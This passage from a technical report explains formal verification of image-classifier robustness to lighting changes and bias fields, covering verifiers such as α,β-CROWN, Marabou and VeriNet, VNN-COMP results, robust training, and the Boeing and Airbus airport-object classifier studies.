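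A verifier can analyze a ReLU network exactly when the image changes along a straight line, as it does when only brightness, contrast or uniform haze varies. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that follows this line through the network layer by layer. As long as a ReLU's input changes linearly, it can cross zero only once, and the algorithm marks that crossing as a breakpoint. Between breakpoints the whole network is linear, so its smallest margin must occur at a breakpoint or at an end of the range.

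In the example, the only breakpoint is b = 0. For a range of ±0.2, the margins at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, and these three values determine the margin across the whole range. In principle, each layer can multiply the number of linear pieces, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report run times of a few seconds on convolutional networks for small images. The method doesn't apply directly to gamma correction, because gamma correction moves the image along a curve.

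### Could one simply try every brightness shift?

For brightness alone, it may be enough to run the network on every distinct image a change can produce, without any of these methods. Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis that does this. The 256 levels of an 8-bit pixel allow at most 511 brightness shifts, from −255 to 255. For gain, they count at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 values to check.

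On a laptop, VeriVis took 5 seconds per photograph to test VGG-19, a large image classifier, on brightness shifts from −100 to 100, and 225 seconds to test it on 32,512 gains between 0.5 and 2. If no image on the complete list changes the classifier's answer, this proves that the answer is robust to those changes for that photograph. The proof is in some ways better than a verifier's, because the actual program runs on the actual pixel values, so the result includes any rounding errors. Enumeration also works for any kind of network, including commercial services whose inner workings are secret.

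For six standard classifiers, between 22 and 43 of the roughly 200 brightness shifts changed the answer for an average photograph. Pei and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which shifts did this, so trying only a few would not have been enough to rule out failures. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a search guided by the gradient of the error.

In an 8-bit image, the Boeing study's brightness range of ±0.05 contains 25 whole-number shifts, and a range of ±0.1 contains 51. A 12-bit camera has only 8,191 possible shifts. An engineer checking brightness alone can therefore apply each shift to the stored image, run the complete software, including any resizing, and check the output. A verifier adds little to this test unless the shifts apply to resized images whose pixel values are no longer whole numbers.

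Checking brightness and contrast changes together takes longer. VeriVis pairs every shift with every gain, so 200 shifts and 32,512 gains produce 6.5 million images for one photograph, which would take about 12.5 hours to check at VGG-19's speed. This list may still miss images from a real camera, because VeriVis rounds the pixels after each change, whereas a camera can apply gain and offset to the signal and round only once. With a single rounding, each pair of an old and a new pixel value defines a line in the plane of b and c where the rounded result changes. These lines divide the plane into as many as two billion regions, each with its own image.

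Enumeration is impractical when a change has several continuous parameters. Ten coefficients with only 20 values each produce about 10^13 images, which VGG-19 would take roughly 1,900 years to process. A network a thousand times faster would still need almost two years, and the values between those chosen would remain untested. The same problem arises when noise is combined with brightness changes, and with bias fields. Researchers built a separate tool, VeriNetBF, for bias fields.

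### Venus, Marabou and α,β-CROWN

Venus, from Imperial College London, combines branch and bound with mixed-integer programming. It splits ReLUs and calculates symbolic bounds until the number of cases reaches a set threshold, then sends the remaining cases to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Kouvaros and colleagues had to rebuild much of Venus for Boeing's keypoint network, which has 75 layers, about two million parameters and connections that skip layers. They also made it start with intervals, the fastest and loosest method. Intervals quickly identify many of the stable ReLUs, which leaves fewer for the slower, more precise methods.

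Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to find how far each image could change before the Airbus runway classifier failed. This meant checking many ranges of change. A network that is robust to contrast changes of up to 30% must also be robust up to 20%, and a counterexample at 20% is also a counterexample at 30%. Binary search over nine contrast ranges therefore needs at most four queries per image, and the average was 3.4.

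For brightness and noise together, the algorithm searches a grid of combinations, starting from the smallest brightness range and the largest noise radius. It moves to a larger brightness range after a proof of robustness and to a smaller noise radius after a counterexample. This traces the boundary between robust and non-robust combinations without visiting most of the grid, and 59% of the answers were deduced without running Marabou. Queries that time out reduce this saving, because an unknown answer can't be used to deduce the answers for neighbouring combinations.

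The third tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It performs symbolic bound propagation on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. For an unstable ReLU, the end points fix the upper line, but the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α part adjusts these slopes to raise the final lower bound on the margin. When the tool splits a ReLU into on and off cases, the β part includes the ReLU's known state in the calculation for each case. For smaller networks, the tool can also use mixed-integer programming.

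### What the current tools can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Neither Venus nor Marabou took part in 2026.

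α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before by the same general approach of bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool called Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the aviation and vision benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
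|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance between aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classification, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
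| Traffic signs, with weights limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex, which took from seconds to days per query on the ACAS Xu networks and left some queries unsettled. Three tools now solve all of these queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query on VGG-16, some of which change only a single pixel, but failed on 77 of the 200 queries for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain many operations other than ReLUs, and the benchmark excludes queries that simple bounds could prove. The taxiing network uses a camera image but has only four inputs, because a generative network produces the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples,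 so no tool proved any image robust.

Another benchmark uses a small version of the object detector YOLO, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 queries. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the right object with enough confidence. It doesn't limit how far the box may move, which matters most for a landing system.

Most of these image benchmarks use noise, so they probably understate how well the same tools could handle changes in brightness or contrast, where only one or two parameters vary.

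### Rounding, bugs and checkable proofs

Errors in a verifier's calculations can make its proof wrong, and rounding is one source of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000003 to 1 twice leaves exactly 1, because each addition is too small to change the result. Adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1 gives about 1.00000012. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two processors that add in a different order. A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

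Kouvaros and colleagues included noise radii of 10^−13 and 10^−8. Both are too small to change a 32-bit pixel value between 0.5 and 1, so those queries test an idealised network more than the program that would run on an aircraft.

Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another submitted a counterexample image slightly outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct. Now the image must lie inside the set, with no tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof.

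Ordinary programming errors are also common. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one. A new tool, Agate, gave 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

Two benchmarks are designed to catch bugs in verifiers. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, and three tools got some wrong. The other contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods, and α,β-CROWN made its only error there. Vibecheck had no penalties, even though its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

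But the competition can miss a false proof, because it accepts a claimed proof unless a tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT received full marks for claiming to have proved all 200 queries, including at least 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and Ladner and colleagues report a warning from the benchmark's designers that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

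The verifier can remedy this by outputting a proof that a separate program can check. For the two-pixel network and shifts up to 0.1, the proof assumes that m is zero or less and derives a contradiction in each of two cases. With the ReLU off, m is 0.2. With the ReLU on, m = 0.2 − 1.5b. Multiplying b ≤ 0.1 by 1.5 gives 1.5b ≤ 0.15, so m is at least 0.05. The checker only needs to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and repeat the arithmetic, which it can do with exact fractions. It doesn't need to check how the verifier found the multiplier 1.5.

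Marabou has had a published method for producing proofs since 2022, and NeuralSAT now has its own. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is length, because a proof must cover every case the verifier examined, and there can be millions. The advantage of proofs is that the program that checks them is far smaller than a verifier, which would matter for tool qualification, aviation's process for deciding how far to trust a software tool.

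## What is a bias field, and how is robustness to it verified?

A bias field describes uneven light, such as a low sun lighting one side of a runway more strongly than the other, by multiplying each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. Brightness and contrast changes can't describe this because they apply the same rule to every pixel.

### Origins in medical imaging

The term "bias field" comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner's magnetic field is never perfectly even, and the coils that pick up the signal respond more strongly to nearby tissue than to distant tissue, so the same kind of tissue can look bright on one side of a scan and dark on the other. Gaillochet, Tezcan and Konukoglu (2020), in *Joint reconstruction and bias field correction for undersampled MR imaging*, list this as one of the differences between training scans and new scans that can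 make a network perform worse.

*MRI bias field correction with an implicitly trained CNN* (2022) explains that bias fields are hard to correct because nobody knows them in advance, and that they impair later automatic steps such as distinguishing types of tissue. The same difficulty arises with aircraft cameras, since a pixel value alone doesn't show whether the asphalt is darker or the light is weaker.

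### Definition and encoding

Let u and v be a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, each running from 0 to 1. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define a bias field of order k as a polynomial in these positions:

$$B(u,v) = \sum_{t=0}^{k}\sum_{g=0}^{k} a_{t,g}\,u^t v^g$$

The changed pixel is then

$$x'_i = B(u_i,v_i)\,x_i$$

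The coefficient a₀,₀ is a uniform gain. The coefficient a₁,₀ makes the image steadily brighter or darker from one side to the other, and higher powers add curvature. If a₀,₀ is 1 and all the others are 0, the image stays the same. The full definition also includes a second polynomial, which is added to each pixel. Brightness and contrast changes are the simplest cases, in which both polynomials are constants.

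This looks harder to verify than a contrast change, but it isn't a new kind of problem. For a fixed image, the pixel value and its position are both known, so

$$x'_i = \sum_{t,g} a_{t,g}\,\big(x_i\,u_i^t\,v_i^g\big)$$

Everything in the brackets is constant, so the changed pixel is linear in the coefficients. A single added layer can calculate it, with the coefficients as inputs and the bracketed numbers as weights. As with contrast, each image needs its own layer.

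The number of inputs depends on which terms the polynomial includes. A polynomial of total degree d in two variables has (d+1)(d+2)/2 coefficients, or 10 for degree three. Henriksen and Lomuscio instead combine every power of u up to k with every power of v up to k. This gives (k+1)² coefficients, or 16 for their third-order fields, which include terms as high as u³v³. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the added layer has 16 inputs, 3,072 outputs and 49,152 weights.

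### A left-right gradient

Take the two pixels from before, 0.6 and 0.4, and a network that is correct when x₁ − x₂ is positive. For this example it is easier to measure the position u from the centre of the image, so that the first pixel is at u = −1 and the second at u = +1. Let the factor be 1 + au. The margin becomes

$$0.6\,(1-a) - 0.4\,(1+a) = 0.2 - a$$

At a = 0.2, the left pixel is 20% darker and the right pixel 20% brighter. Both are now 0.48, so the margin is zero. As shown earlier, this network withstands every positive uniform gain and every unclipped brightness shift, so robustness to brightness and contrast changes does not guarantee robustness to uneven light.

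The effect in this example depends on the two pixels being far apart. In an image 32 pixels wide, the same gradient changes the factor by only about 0.013 from one pixel to the next. If the pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4 were neighbours in the middle of the image, the margin would drop from 0.2 to about 0.194. The gradient therefore barely affects small filters that detect local edges, but it can strongly affect units that compare distant parts of an image.

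### Searching for harmful fields

The added layer also makes a network easy to attack. An attacker can calculate how the margin changes with each coefficient, then adjust the coefficients to lower the margin. In the two-pixel example, the slope with respect to a is −1, so the attacker increases a and finds the failure at 0.2.

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, attacked chest X-ray networks with bias fields, which occur naturally when an X-ray is taken badly. The resulting images look more realistic than images covered in noise. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, similarly argue that changes to individual pixels have little relevance to medical images.

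Bias fields can increase a network's errors even without an attacker, as indicated by a test of radiotherapy networks that predict how strong each part of a radiation beam should be. In *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026), one network's predictions had nearly the same similarity score under a severe field as under a mild one (0.73 against 0.75), but its upper-quartile error in beam energy rose from 7.33 to 9.65. The effect wasn't uniform, as two of the four main networks had slightly lower energy errors under the severe field. The example is still a reason to measure the error that matters in use, which for a landing system is in metres, rather than judge a network by whether its output looks right.

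### How uneven may the light be?

A proof depends on the limits placed on the coefficients. Henriksen and Lomuscio let the constant term vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients between −ε/15 and ε/15. They took these limits from the earlier verification work on VeriNetBF.

The limits concentrate most of the permitted unevenness near one corner of the image. At the corner where u and v are both 0, only the constant term contributes, so the factor stays within ε of 1. In the centre, the factor can differ from 1 by up to about 1.17ε. At the opposite corner, where u and v are both 1, all 16 coefficients contribute fully and the difference can reach 2ε.

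Light that varies only from left to right can change the factor even less, because only the coefficients of u, u² and u³ contribute. The factor can change by at most 3ε/15 = 0.2ε across the image, which is 1.2% when ε = 0.06. The gradient from the two-pixel example, written with positions from 0 to 1, is 0.8 + 0.4u. Its slope of 0.4 is a hundred times the limit of 0.004 on the coefficient of u.

Raising ε doesn't solve this, because it also widens the range of the uniform gain. A slope of 0.4 would require ε = 6, and the gain could then be anything from −5 to 7. No classifier can be robust across that whole range, because at zero gain the image can be completely black.

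A better set would limit the factor itself, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 at every pixel. Because the factor is linear in the coefficients, these limits are linear inequalities, which a mixed-integer optimiser or an SMT solver can accept directly. Tools that only accept a separate interval for each input would need a larger set that encloses this one.

### VeriNetBF and the competition benchmark

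VeriNetBF is the best-known verifier built for bias fields. It extends VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio developed at Imperial College London and described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. VeriNet calculates symbolic bounds and passes them to a linear optimiser, which may return a counterexample that exists only because the bounds are loose. VeriNet then starts from that counterexample to search for a real one, and if the search fails, it splits the node likely to have the greatest effect on the output.

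Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, extended this tool with the layer that calculates the bias field, support for graphics processors, a preliminary pass with symbolic bounds, and splitting of the input ranges. Splitting is practical because there are only 16 inputs, but halving every range just once would still produce 65,536 cases, so the verifier has to choose which ranges to split.

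They used the tool on networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and fastMRI (scans from New York University). The models had up to 11 million adjustable parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, compared with about 8,000 ReLUs in the Airbus runway classifier.

A tool's ability to analyse a large network does not show how often it reaches an answer. A benchmark that the VeriNet team submitted to VNN-COMP in 2022 gives some indication of this for a smaller network, with eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 nodes. Its 72 queries use CIFAR-10 images, each with ε = 0.06 and a five-minute limit. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that VeriNet proved robustness in 69 queries, found a counterexample in one and left two unresolved.

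α,β-CROWN had exactly the same totals. The other verifiers did much worse: MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, proved 36, Marabou 27 and nnenum four. Few inputs therefore don't guarantee an easy problem, and the choice of tool matters. Marabou's result is relevant here because Elboher and colleagues used Marabou for the Airbus classifier, though on a network with far fewer ReLUs.

Two other tools, CGDTest and VERAPAK, claimed that the network was robust in all 72 queries. Both were wrong on the one query that had a real counterexample. CGDTest is a testing program that looks for failures by following the slope of the error, so finding none doesn't prove that the network is robust. It still finished second on this benchmark, ahead of VeriNet, because it earned 121 bonus points for speed and lost only 100 for its wrong answer.

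*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports the same 69 proofs, one counterexample and two unknowns for α,β-CROWN, which took 1,553.5 seconds in total, or about 22 seconds per query. The benchmark also appeared in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), but no longer counted towards the score.

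The result of 69 out of 72 is good evidence that verifiers can handle 16 coefficients together, but weak evidence that the network withstands strongly uneven light. If the benchmark follows the coefficient limits described above, a white pixel in the most affected corner can change by 0.12, or about 31 of the 256 brightness levels, whereas the large residual networks in the same competition faced noise of only one level per pixel. But most of the permitted change is a uniform gain of up to 6%, and a purely left-right gradient can't exceed 1.2%, as calculated above.

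### Training a network to withstand bias fields

If verification shows that a network is fragile, an engineer can try to train a more robust one. The simplest approach is to add altered images to the training data. Computer Vision News (2020) describes a project that did this for MRI by generating bias fields that are difficult for the network. This training often helps, but it covers only the bias fields used during training.

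Henriksen and Lomuscio instead build the bounds into training. Their tool, ROBNET, adds a bias-field layer for each training image, followed by ReLUs that clip the pixels to the valid range. It calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score under any permitted field. Training reduces this limit along with the ordinary classification error. Images already proved robust add nothing to the limit, and ROBNET leaves out images that the network misclassifies even without a bias field.

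The difficulty is that the usual bounds for such training are intervals, which are very loose for bias fields. Suppose that both a uniform gain c and a left-right gradient a can vary in the two-pixel example, with c between 0.9 and 1.1 and a between −0.1 and 0.1. The pixels are

$$x_1 = 0.6\,(c-a), \qquad x_2 = 0.4\,(c+a)$$

Interval propagation gives a minimum of 0.48 for x₁ and a maximum of 0.48 for x₂, so the margin could be zero. But these two values can't occur together, because x₁ reaches its minimum when c is 0.9 and x₂ reaches its maximum when c is 1.1. Symbolic propagation keeps the margin as the formula 0.2c − a, whose smallest value is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08. Since this is positive, the network is proved robust.

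Henriksen and Lomuscio prove a general version of this for brightness. If b varies between −λ and λ, the added layer gives every pixel its own interval from x_i − λ to x_i + λ, just as noise of size λ would. From that layer on, interval propagation computes the same bounds for a brightness shift as for noise, so having only one input no longer helps.

Their alternative uses symbolic bounds twice. One pass goes forward through the network and expresses the limits of every node as formulas in the bias-field coefficients. A second pass starts at the output and works backwards, using the limits from the first pass at each ReLU. The total work is about

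$$(n_b + 2n_i + 3)$$

times that of running the network once, where n_i is the number of inputs and n_b the number of output limits. With 16 coefficients and ten classes, that is a factor of 45. Separate noise on each of the 3,072 colour values would make it 6,157. The method is practical for bias fields precisely because they have so few coefficients.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a network with 62,000 ReLUs. An ordinary network with the same structure classified 82.9% of the unaltered test images correctly. "Proved" is the share of all test images for which symbolic bounds prove the answer both correct and robust.

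| ε | Accuracy, interval training | Accuracy, symbolic training | Proved, ordinary network | Proved, interval training | Proved, symbolic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 81.0% | 41.2% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 79.6% | 5.7% | 64.9% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 54.8% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 49.6% | 70.2% |
| 40 | 46.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 62.9% |

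Henriksen and Lomuscio summarise the gain as "up to 31% higher certified robustness", meaning a difference in percentage points at ε = 40. The best interval network reached 35.2%, and the best symbolic network reached 66.1% after they gave the robustness part of the training more weight than in the table. Both networks were trained for robustness, so the figure does not measure the gain over ordinary training. The gain came with a 6.3-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 82.9% to 76.6%.

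The two-pixel network shows how such a drawback can arise. If training changes the calculation from x₁ − x₂ to x₁ − 0.5x₂, the margin under a gradient becomes 0.4 − 0.8a, and the network withstands gradients up to a = 0.5 instead of 0.2. It gains this robustness by favouring positive results, so it gets the mirror image wrong. With pixels 0.4 and 0.6, the result should be negative, but the new network gives +0.1.

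The loss of accuracy was much smaller for a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI slices. At ε = 40, symbolic training raised the share of slices proved robust from zero to 96.6%, while accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.4%. With interval training, the share reached only 44.3%. Robustness may be easier to achieve here than on CIFAR-10 because the task has four classes and fairly uniform images.

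These numbers are hard to apply elsewhere because Henriksen and Lomuscio list ε as whole numbers without a unit. Taken literally, ε = 40 would allow negative gains, so the values are probably hundredths or 255ths. The uniform gain would then range from 0.6 to 1.4 if they are hundredths, or from 0.84 to 1.16 if they are 255ths.

Symbolic bounds alone are also incomplete, so the zeros for the ordinary network don't mean that it fails on every image. VeriNet's 69 proofs in the competition were for a different network, but they suggest that complete methods can prove considerably more. So some of ROBNET's gain probably comes from making networks easier to verify rather than more robust.

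The symbolic method also makes training slower. Each pass through the training data took 253 to 273 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary training. For a larger network with 230,000 ReLUs, it took 703 seconds instead of 31. The extra time is needed only during development, and the trained network runs as fast as one trained the ordinary way.

### What bias fields would capture on an aircraft

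No published study appears to have verified an aircraft's vision network against bias fields. Network size is unlikely to be the reason for the Airbus classifier, because it has fewer ReLUs than the competition network and takes images of the same width and height. The harder task would be to choose limits on the bias field that match real lighting.

Vignetting fits the model well. If the lens darkens the picture in proportion to the square of the distance from the centre, the factor has no powers above u² and v², so a third-order field can reproduce it exactly. Gentle shading from a low sun and the broad shadow of a thin cloud probably also fit well.

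The camera's tone curve changes how strongly a bias field affects the stored image. With the common power-law curve, a field that ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 in the light ranges from about 0.90 to 1.09 in the stored image. A logarithmic curve turns the field into an additive one, which the full definition includes but the experiments with ROBNET leave out.

Haze that thickens with distance needs a small change to the formula. If A is the haze brightness and T(v) the share of light that gets through at height v in the image, then

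$$x'_i = A + T(v_i)\,(x_i - A)$$

If T is a polynomial, this is still affine in the coefficients. In the earlier runway example, this share falls from a half at 3 km to a quarter at 6 km. On a three-degree approach, a straight line between these two values is never more than about 0.02 from the true share, so a low-order polynomial is accurate enough within a crop of the runway. It would fit a whole frame badly, because distance increases very quickly towards the horizon.

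A smooth bias field represents sharp shadows poorly. If a shadow halves the light, the factor drops from 1 to 0.5 between two neighbouring pixels. A smooth field hardly changes over that distance, so it must be wrong by about 0.25 on at least one side of the edge. The model also doesn't cover lens flare, reflections from wet surfaces or runway lights at night.

A different added layer could handle shadows with a fixed outline. It would multiply each pixel x_i inside the outline by s and leave the others unchanged, so the shadow's depth s would be the only input. A verifier could then cover every depth from faint to black in one query, but each new outline would need a separate query.

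## How robust are the tested classifiers of airport objects?

The main results for classifiers of airport objects come from two studies, one on a Boeing network and one on an Airbus network. Only the Airbus study covers changes in light.

### Boeing's open-category classifier

The Boeing network, which Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified in 2021, was meant to detect kinds of object that were absent from its training images. Boeing trained it on pictures of vehicles and people, and used aeroplanes as the unfamiliar objects. The network calculates one score for "vehicle" and another for "person". If neither score reaches its threshold, it reports a novel object. Its overall error rate on unaltered images was 30%.

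The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues picked 20 correctly classified images at random and tested the network only against noise, with a two-hour limit per query.

| Noise radius ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels of an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. A noise ball of radius 0.0001 or 0.001 around such an image therefore contains no other 8-bit image, so the 26 proofs have little practical value. A radius of 0.01 allows a change of two levels, but the verifier proved nothing at that radius. In one of the counterexamples it found there, a vehicle was misclassified as a "novel object", a fairly mild error because the system would still raise an alarm.

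Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues named changes in saturation and contrast, along with geometric changes, among the properties that researchers should verify next.

### The Airbus classifier

Three years later, Elboher and colleagues verified a much smaller network against changes in brightness and contrast. They presented the work at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in San Diego in autumn 2024.

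The images are greyscale crops of 224 × 224 pixels, each centred on one object and reduced to 32 × 32, so each remaining pixel stands for 49 original ones. The network labels each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative", and it classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. Verification covered only these 1,145, because there is no point in showing that a wrong answer stays the same. Elboher and colleagues say that Airbus will not use this network in its products as it stands and is developing more robust ones.

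The tests covered contrast changes with γ from 0.1 to 0.9, as well as every combination of five noise radii (0 to 0.2) and six brightness limits (0 to 0.5). A single query could run for 6.25 hours, and the analysis of one image for 80 hours.

### How the search saves queries

Nine contrast ranges for 1,145 images make 10,305 questions, which the binary search described earlier answered with 3,915 runs of the verifier.

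According to the counts in the appendix, the search began with γ = 0.5 for every image. The verifier proved 839 images robust, which meant they were also robust for the four smaller ranges. It found counterexamples for the other 306, which therefore were not robust for the four larger ranges either. The verifier then tested the 839 at γ = 0.7 and the 306 at γ = 0.2. Each image needed one or two more queries after that.

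Brightness and noise together form a grid of 30 combinations. Suppose an image withstands noise of 0.05 but not 0.1, and adding a brightness shift of 0.1 to noise of 0.05 breaks it. The search starts with no brightness shift and noise of 0.2. It finds counterexamples at 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, each of which rules out that noise radius for all brightness limits. After proving robustness at 0.05, the search raises the brightness limit to 0.1, where a counterexample rules out noise of 0.05 for that limit and all higher ones. Only brightness without noise is left, and a binary search over its five limits takes two or three queries, which brings the total for the grid to seven or eight.

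Each answer eliminates either a noise radius or a brightness limit, so ten queries are enough for any image if the verifier always reaches an answer. The actual average was about 12 queries per image. The appendix reports proofs or counterexamples for roughly 8,200 of the 13,231 runs, so most of the other 5,000 probably ended without a result, and each run that does so triggers extra queries.

### Results for contrast, brightness and noise

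The table shows selected results for one kind of change at a time. The contrast rows cover all 1,145 images. The other rows cover 1,097, because Elboher and colleagues left out 48 images that exceeded the 80-hour limit.

| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| | γ = 0.3 | 1,009 | 136 | 0 |
| | γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
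| | γ = 0.7 | 490 | 654 | 1 |
| | γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Brightness | β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| | β = 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
| | β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| | ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| | ε = 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |
| | ε = 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

The classifier withstands moderate changes in lighting on most images. A contrast range of γ = 0.5 lets the contrast fall or rise by half, and 73% of the images are robust to this whole range. At γ = 0.9, the contrast can fall to a tenth of its original value, which leaves every pixel within 0.075 of the same dark grey. Even so, 241 images are robust to this range, which is more surprising than the 901 that are not.

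For brightness, 87% of the 1,097 images are robust at β = 0.5. If all 48 omitted images had failed, the share would still be 84%. But as explained earlier, these proofs don't apply to overexposed images.

The study's appendix lists five contrast queries with unknown results: one each at γ = 0.7 and 0.8, and three at 0.9. These are not a misprint, because the appendix adds up to 3,915 runs only when they are included. According to the main text, every contrast query finished without a timeout, and the five had average run times between 52 and 59 seconds, far below the limit of 22,500 seconds. The search also records a result as unknown when the verifier runs out of memory or reports an error, which probably explains these five and would make the text and appendix consistent. Whatever the cause, five open cases among more than 10,000 don't affect the conclusions.

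The undecided noise queries matter much more. At ε = 0.05 the verifier left 537 images undecided, almost half. It proved 21% of all images robust and found counterexamples for 30%, so the true share of robust images lies between 21% and 70%. Elboher and colleagues plot the percentage of proved images, and a reader could easily mistake the other 79% for failures.

Noise also took much longer to verify than brightness. A proof for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average. For noise alone, the average was about five minutes at ε = 0.05 and 31 minutes at ε = 0.1, counting only the queries that finished.

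### Is noise the greater weakness?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is similarly robust to brightness and contrast changes, and significantly more sensitive to noise. Noise of a given size includes every brightness shift of that size, so the classifier must be at least as sensitive to noise as to brightness, and the experiments only show how large the difference is.

At size 0.1, 97.8% of the images are robust to brightness changes. At most 24.4% are robust to noise, counting both the 14 images proved robust and the 254 undecided ones. The gap is therefore at least 73 percentage points.

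Part of the gap between the effects of noise and brightness comes from the number of pixels. For a unit that adds up 1,024 pixels with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, noise of up to ε per pixel can change the sum by up to 10.24ε, because it can push each pixel in whichever direction does the most harm. A brightness shift of b moves all pixels the same way, so the positive and negative weights largely cancel. If the signs are random, the sum typically changes by only about 0.32b, which is 32 times less for b = ε. Many image classifiers would probably show a large gap for this reason, regardless of what they had learned about light.

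Brightness changes and noise of the same size also aren't equally likely in operation. A passing cloud can easily shift brightness by 0.1, whereas the noise in a counterexample is a pattern chosen to cause an error. Random sensor noise is less harmful, particularly here, because if the reduction to 32 × 32 averages each block of 49 pixels, it makes independent noise about seven times smaller. The noise results are therefore poor evidence of how the classifier would handle an ordinary grainy picture.

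Elboher and colleagues find the results somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce some of the noise but can't predict the light. This is reasonable when noise and brightness shifts occur separately, but brightness reduced robustness considerably in the tests that combined them. With noise of 0.05, the number of images proved robust fell from 235 without a brightness shift to 194 at β = 0.1, 100 at β = 0.3 and 52 at β = 0.5. Some of this decline may only reflect harder queries, but the number of counterexamples also rose, from 325 to 533 at β = 0.4. The appendix describes the effect of brightness as minor, which fits the results without noise much better than the combined results.

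One number in the appendix must be wrong. For noise of 0.05 and β = 0.5, it lists 1,093 counterexamples and 52 proofs. That makes 1,145 images, but this part of the study covers only 1,097. Any counterexample at noise 0.05 would also be one at noise 0.1, where the appendix lists only 936. The 1,093 may include undecided images.

The claim that brightness and contrast affect the classifier similarly depends on how the two are compared. When they are compared by the largest change to any pixel, the classifier is less robust to contrast. A contrast change of γ = 0.5 alters a white pixel by 0.37 and most others by less, and 73% of the images are robust to it. A brightness shift of 0.4 alters every pixel by more than 0.37, yet 90% of the images are robust to it.

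### What the accuracy and image size limit

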